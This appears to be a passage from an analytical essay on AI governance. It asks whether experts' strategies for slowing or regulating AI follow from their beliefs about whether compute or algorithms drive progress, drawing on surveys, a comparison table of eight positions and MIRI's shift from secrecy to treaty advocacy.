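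Sceptics can also point to scale-dependent algorithms. Suppose researchers discover a method that helps only slightly at the current scale, and developers then increase training compute 1,000-fold. The method now looks very valuable, so an estimate of r based on that period is high. During an explosion, training compute would stay roughly constant, so developers would never get most of the benefit of such a method.

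Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because of how companies probably measure their progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company calculates that its algorithms have become 3.3 times as efficient. To correct for scale, it should train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

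The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. The comparison between the LSTM and the transformer covers a much larger increase in compute. At 4.1-fold a year, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between 2017 and 2023. Estimates of r from long historical studies could therefore be far too high even if companies' yearly figures are nearly right.

Davidson's modest correction could still matter if r is close to 1. On a log scale, a 2.5-fold gain is about 24 percent smaller than a 3.3-fold gain, and r falls by the same proportion. An estimate of 1.5 would become 1.14, which is still high enough for an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.91, which is too low. His numbers are invented, and he is guessing how companies make the calculation, so the real correction could be larger or smaller.

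Companies could replace much of this guesswork with data. Cunningham and colleagues want them to report how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models. Davidson also asks companies to publish data that would show whether an explosion is likely. To make his correction, a company needs a scaling curve for last year's methods and the performance of this year's methods at last year's scale. If it already has the curve, it needs only one more training run, which in his example is a third the size of its newest.

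## Whether people's strategies follow from their beliefs

Better data from AI companies could settle some of the disagreements about what drives AI progress. It would settle disagreements about strategy only if people's strategies depend on those beliefs. One way to test this is to ask the same people which inputs to AI progress matter most and which policies they want, then check whether the answers are correlated. No major survey of AI experts seems to have done this, though several have covered one of these topics and a few have come close to covering both.

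### What the surveys asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. One question asked how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of a given input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. They still considered all five inputs important, including funding and work on datasets, and individual answers varied enormously.

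The ranking is weak evidence that compute matters most, because the cuts weren't the same size. Halving funding means half the money, but the fall in computing costs was halved on a log scale, so a 100-fold fall would become a 10-fold one. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0 or 100 percent.

The survey also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one. The main results don't show whether people who credited compute answered differently from people who credited algorithms.

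Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Their answers correlated with their beliefs about whether AI can be controlled. On a five-point scale, agreement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly averaged 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who wanted it never to be built.

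The survey question closest to the topic of what drives AI progress was whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Only 27 percent of respondents thought so, and this belief wasn't part of any of the strongest correlations Field found. The pace of AI development people want therefore seems more closely related to how controllable they expect AI to be than to their opinion of current methods. But the sample was small, with a response rate of about 10 percent, and a correlation can't show which belief came first.

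Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked much more about strategy. In late 2022 the think tank sent it to 229 people who knew the field well, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding each of 53 goals, and described their overall plan for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI. They also estimated the risk of catastrophe and when such AI would arrive. These answers could show whether people's strategies correlate with their risk estimates or timelines, but the listed topics don't include beliefs about what drives AI progress.

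The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's predictions from late 2025 about AI research and data centres, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports predictions from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. So beliefs about speed affect how dangerous AI seems. However, the published highlights don't include policy preferences. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but people can expect a restriction without wanting it.

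Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked the same people about both AI progress and policy. Economists gave a 61 percent chance that progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, and members of the public gave 59 percent. Yet 57 percent of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of the economists.

Even forecasts of a policy's effects were a poor guide to who supported it. Economists typically expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or on the share of people in the workforce, but 62 percent supported it. They typically expected the largest boost to growth from a federal programme to accelerate AI, but fewer (56 percent) supported that. They evidently cared about things the forecasts didn't cover. The policies were mostly economic, and the closest to a limit on AI development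 was a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to the question of strategy for AI research. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. The interviews covered how AI might automate AI research, what could hold it back, and what governments and companies should do. Twenty researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the researchers were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response when crossed.

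The interviews also showed the reverse pattern, in which people with different beliefs wanted the same policy. Academics doubted explosive growth more than company researchers did, but almost everyone wanted more transparency. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed, so this is more useful as an example of the pattern than as a measure of how common it is.

Some policies attract wide support because they don't depend on any particular theory of progress. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues) found overwhelming support among 51 experts for practices such as assessing risks before release and letting outsiders audit models. An audit is useful whether a model became dangerous through better data or more chips.

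### Eight documented cases

A more detailed test is to compare the beliefs and proposals of people who have published both. The third column of this table gives the strategy a reader might infer from the belief alone.

| Who | Belief about progress | Strategy it suggests | Strategy held | Premise that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and co-authors | Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute | Cap training compute | Use compute to choose which models to test | Compute is only a rough guide to danger |
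| MIRI | Chips and algorithms both matter | Limit both | Limit both, and halt frontier training | Superintelligence built soon could well kill everyone |
| AI Futures Project | Chips and algorithms matter about equally | Limit both and guard the algorithms | Add chips, slow algorithmic work and publish it | Chips are easier to guard, and bad regulation is worse than leaks |
| Amodei | AI increasingly speeds up AI research | Stop AI from doing that research | Slow it down, and keep export controls | Companies can make AI safe, and authoritarian states must not get there first |
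| Kaplan | Algorithms have dominated recent gains | Restrict research or hide it | Combine several measures of what models can do | Measuring results works whatever produced them |
| Hooker | Data and later optimisation matter, so compute is a poor guide to risk | Abandon compute thresholds | Rank each year's models on several risk measures | Regulators still need a way to choose models to inspect |
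| Byrnes | A new algorithm may need little hardware | Restrict research | Work out how to align the new AI before it arrives | Too many groups could build it to stop them all |
| Kapoor and co-authors | Capabilities will keep improving quickly | Slow development | Strengthen society's defences | Harm depends mostly on how people use AI |

Hooker and Byrnes don't state their premises in quite this form, but their proposals make little sense without similar ones. The others argue openly for their premises.

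MIRI's strategy is the closest to what its belief about progress suggests, but that belief explains only why a treaty should cover research as well as chips. The case for a halt depends on MIRI's separate belief that AI is dangerous. Someone who agreed with its researchers only about algorithms could conclude that governments should fund more research on them.

This pattern holds for most of the table. If someone already wants to slow AI down, a belief about what drives progress helps them work out which input to limit and how long the limit would last. It helps much less in deciding whether to slow AI down.

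### Which inconsistencies remain

Some positions that are often called inconsistent turn out to be consistent once their missing premises are supplied. Hooker can attack compute thresholds and still propose a cut-off of her own, because she objects to fixed numbers based on one crude measure. Kaplan can attribute most of the recent progress to algorithms while Anthropic supports a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since the company wants regulators to look at capabilities as well. Plan A can treat better algorithms as a risk and still call for publishing them, as long as regulators really do slow the research.

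The criticism of Amodei is partly right. The waiting period he proposes wouldn't by itself provide the extra year or two he wants, but the rest of his outline could, because it would let the government block training.

Amodei admits another tension in his position. He calls Anthropic's strategy of setting an example a "Race to the Top", and asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Setting an example works better for a company in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The strategy is consistent if the influence reduces risk by more than the extra speed adds, but nobody has measured either effect.

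Kapoor and co-authors have a harder problem because they rely on slow-moving institutions to adopt defences in time. This objection is weaker for attacks that need laboratories and materials, but it still applies to hacking.

MIRI's draft treaty might restrict some of the alignment research it is meant to leave time for. One way to resolve this conflict is to assume that the most valuable alignment research is theoretical. A supporter of research restrictions makes this assumption in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, arguing that the work done by MIRI and Byrnes needs hardly any compute and won't need much for decades. Researchers who learn mainly by experimenting on large models would reject this assumption, so for them the conflict would remain.

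### The same belief with different strategies

Supporters of Plan A and Plan S mostly agree that chips and algorithms both matter and that chips are easier to control. However, only Plan A would let AI keep improving.

In one exchange in the same discussion, the disagreement stems from two other premises. A commenter who favoured a longer delay suggested that people could be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. On that view, ten years of supervised progress would be far too short. The commenter would use a longer pause to make people more intelligent, for example through genetics, and then let them decide about superintelligence.

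The commenter also thought Plan A's designers preferred their own plan partly because they didn't see what people would do differently with more time. One designer replied that people could prepare in other ways, such as by improving public understanding of AI and developing reliable lie detectors. The designer also doubted that enhancement would help as much as the commenter hoped, because enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. Raising the intelligence of the whole population would be almost impossible within 30 years, and very unlikely within 60.

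Neither side had to change its view of algorithms to reach a different strategy, but both plans would be harder to maintain if a small secret project could soon train a dangerous model.

The two camps also need many of the same things from governments today. Barnett argues that slowing AI or steering it in a safer direction takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, because in every case governments have to find the chips and check how people use them. He adds that a government would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Somebody who hasn't chosen between the plans can therefore support tracking chips now. Chip tracking wouldn't satisfy people who want to rely on liability or company reports, which need much less monitoring.

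### Different beliefs with the same strategy

People with different beliefs can arrive at the same policy, such as export controls. Amodei values these controls because he expects whoever has the most chips to keep the lead, while Scher and Thiergart note that the controls could make limits on AI easier to negotiate.

Those reasons lead to different policies later on. Someone who wants a lasting American lead has reason to keep the controls even if China accepts inspections. Someone who wants an agreement might offer China chips in return for accepting inspections, as Belfield's proposal would. Both support the controls now, but they could disagree as soon as negotiations began.

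Anthropic's statements over time offer a test of whether its policy follows from its beliefs about progress. Amodei repeated that the United States should maintain export controls while seeking to cooperate with China on safety. Only a month later, Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the recent progress. If the policy depended simply on compute having driven past gains, Kaplan's account should have weakened it.

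The missing premise is that AI research itself needs chips, so export controls could slow Chinese companies anyway. Anthropic's position is consistent, but it is also convenient for an American company that competes with those companies. The historical record can't show whether this reasoning or the commercial interest matters more to Anthropic.

### What changed at MIRI

MIRI seems at first to have switched from controlling ideas to advocating controls on chips. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because a better understanding of how minds work could help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI. By 2025 its researchers were publishing detailed plans for an international limit on chips.

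The belief that ideas matter remains, since the draft treaty also restricts research. MIRI's expectations for its own work changed more. In 2020 it reported that its main new line of research had made much less progress than hoped. In January 2024 it announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without a slowdown. It had also seen politicians and the public become far more willing to discuss extreme AI risks after ChatGPT's release.

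The two policies also serve different purposes. MIRI could keep its own results private without anyone's permission, but this affected only its own small contribution to AI progress. A treaty could affect everyone else's, but there was little point in proposing one until governments might listen. Meanwhile, chips had become a much better target, because the compute used for notable models, at its usual rate of growth, rises roughly 16,000-fold in seven years.

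MIRI changed its strategy without much change in its beliefs about what drives AI progress. This fits the rest of the evidence, because MIRI instead revised its estimate of how hard alignment would be and what governments might agree to.

### Other explanations for people's strategies

How hard people expect alignment to be explains the cases best. It separates Plan A from Plan S, and it helps explain why MIRI wants a halt and Amodei doesn't. Amodei makes his position depend on it, writing that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The supporter of research restrictions in the *AI 2040* discussion puts the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control at 98 percent if the leading companies continue roughly as they have. Someone who believed that would find a 60-day wait inadequate, whatever they thought about chips.

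Timelines explain less about which strategy people prefer. MIRI's researchers and Amodei both think dangerous AI could arrive soon, yet they disagree about whether to halt its development. But timelines affect which version of a strategy is practical. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years can't wait for the tamper-resistant chip meters that a treaty might use, and has a stronger reason to start with rules for the few companies at the frontier.

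Views of China explain some disagreements that views of alignment don't. Lifland and Amodei both want to slow AI research and worry about a Chinese lead. But Lifland hopes an American pause would help persuade China to negotiate, while Amodei considers a pause unworkable and wants to pursue cooperation from a position of strength. Evidence that China would accept inspections could bring them closer together. Evidence about algorithms would help mainly by showing how quickly China could catch up.

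Commercial interest is hard to rule out as a motive for anyone who works at an AI company. It explains well why no leading company proposes to shut itself down, but it doesn't explain as well why Anthropic supports a lower compute threshold, which the company expects to affect its own models more than most competitors', or why it decided to delay training its next model. A company might still accept such disadvantages to improve its reputation or avoid stricter laws later.

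Company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, but here too, affiliation alone doesn't show why. They may have seen better evidence inside their companies, or the companies may attract people who already expect rapid progress. A belief in explosive growth also makes their employers' work sound more important.

People may also choose their beliefs to fit the policies they like. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014. In their experiments, Republicans were more willing to accept a forecast of global warming when the proposed remedy relied on the free market rather than on regulation. Similarly, liberals who favoured gun control played down violent break-ins when the suggested remedy was looser gun laws.

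The same thing could easily happen with AI. Someone who dislikes controls on research has a motive to believe that chips matter most, and someone who dislikes restrictions on chips has a motive to believe that better algorithms will soon make those restrictions pointless. But people in this debate have also published or accepted findings that were awkward for their own side. Scher's high estimates of algorithmic progress make the chip limits in his own draft treaty look less durable, although they also strengthen its case for restricting research. backslashN, who supports compute agreements, accepted Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news, though it would have been easier to dispute it.

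Field ran an experiment that is relevant here, though it had a different purpose. Participants read one of four short texts, including an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a news article that didn't mention extreme risks. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. This may be because people defend the views they already hold, or because a few minutes of reading is too little to change an expert's mind.

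A better experiment would give everyone the same evidence that algorithms drive AI progress, but vary the remedy. Half of the participants would read that governments should restrict research, and the other half that governments should publish it. If people accepted the evidence more readily when they liked the remedy, solution aversion would be part of the explanation. The researchers could then ask how hard participants expect alignment to be and whether they think China would keep an agreement, and check whether beliefs about what drives progress still predicted preferred strategies after accounting for those answers.
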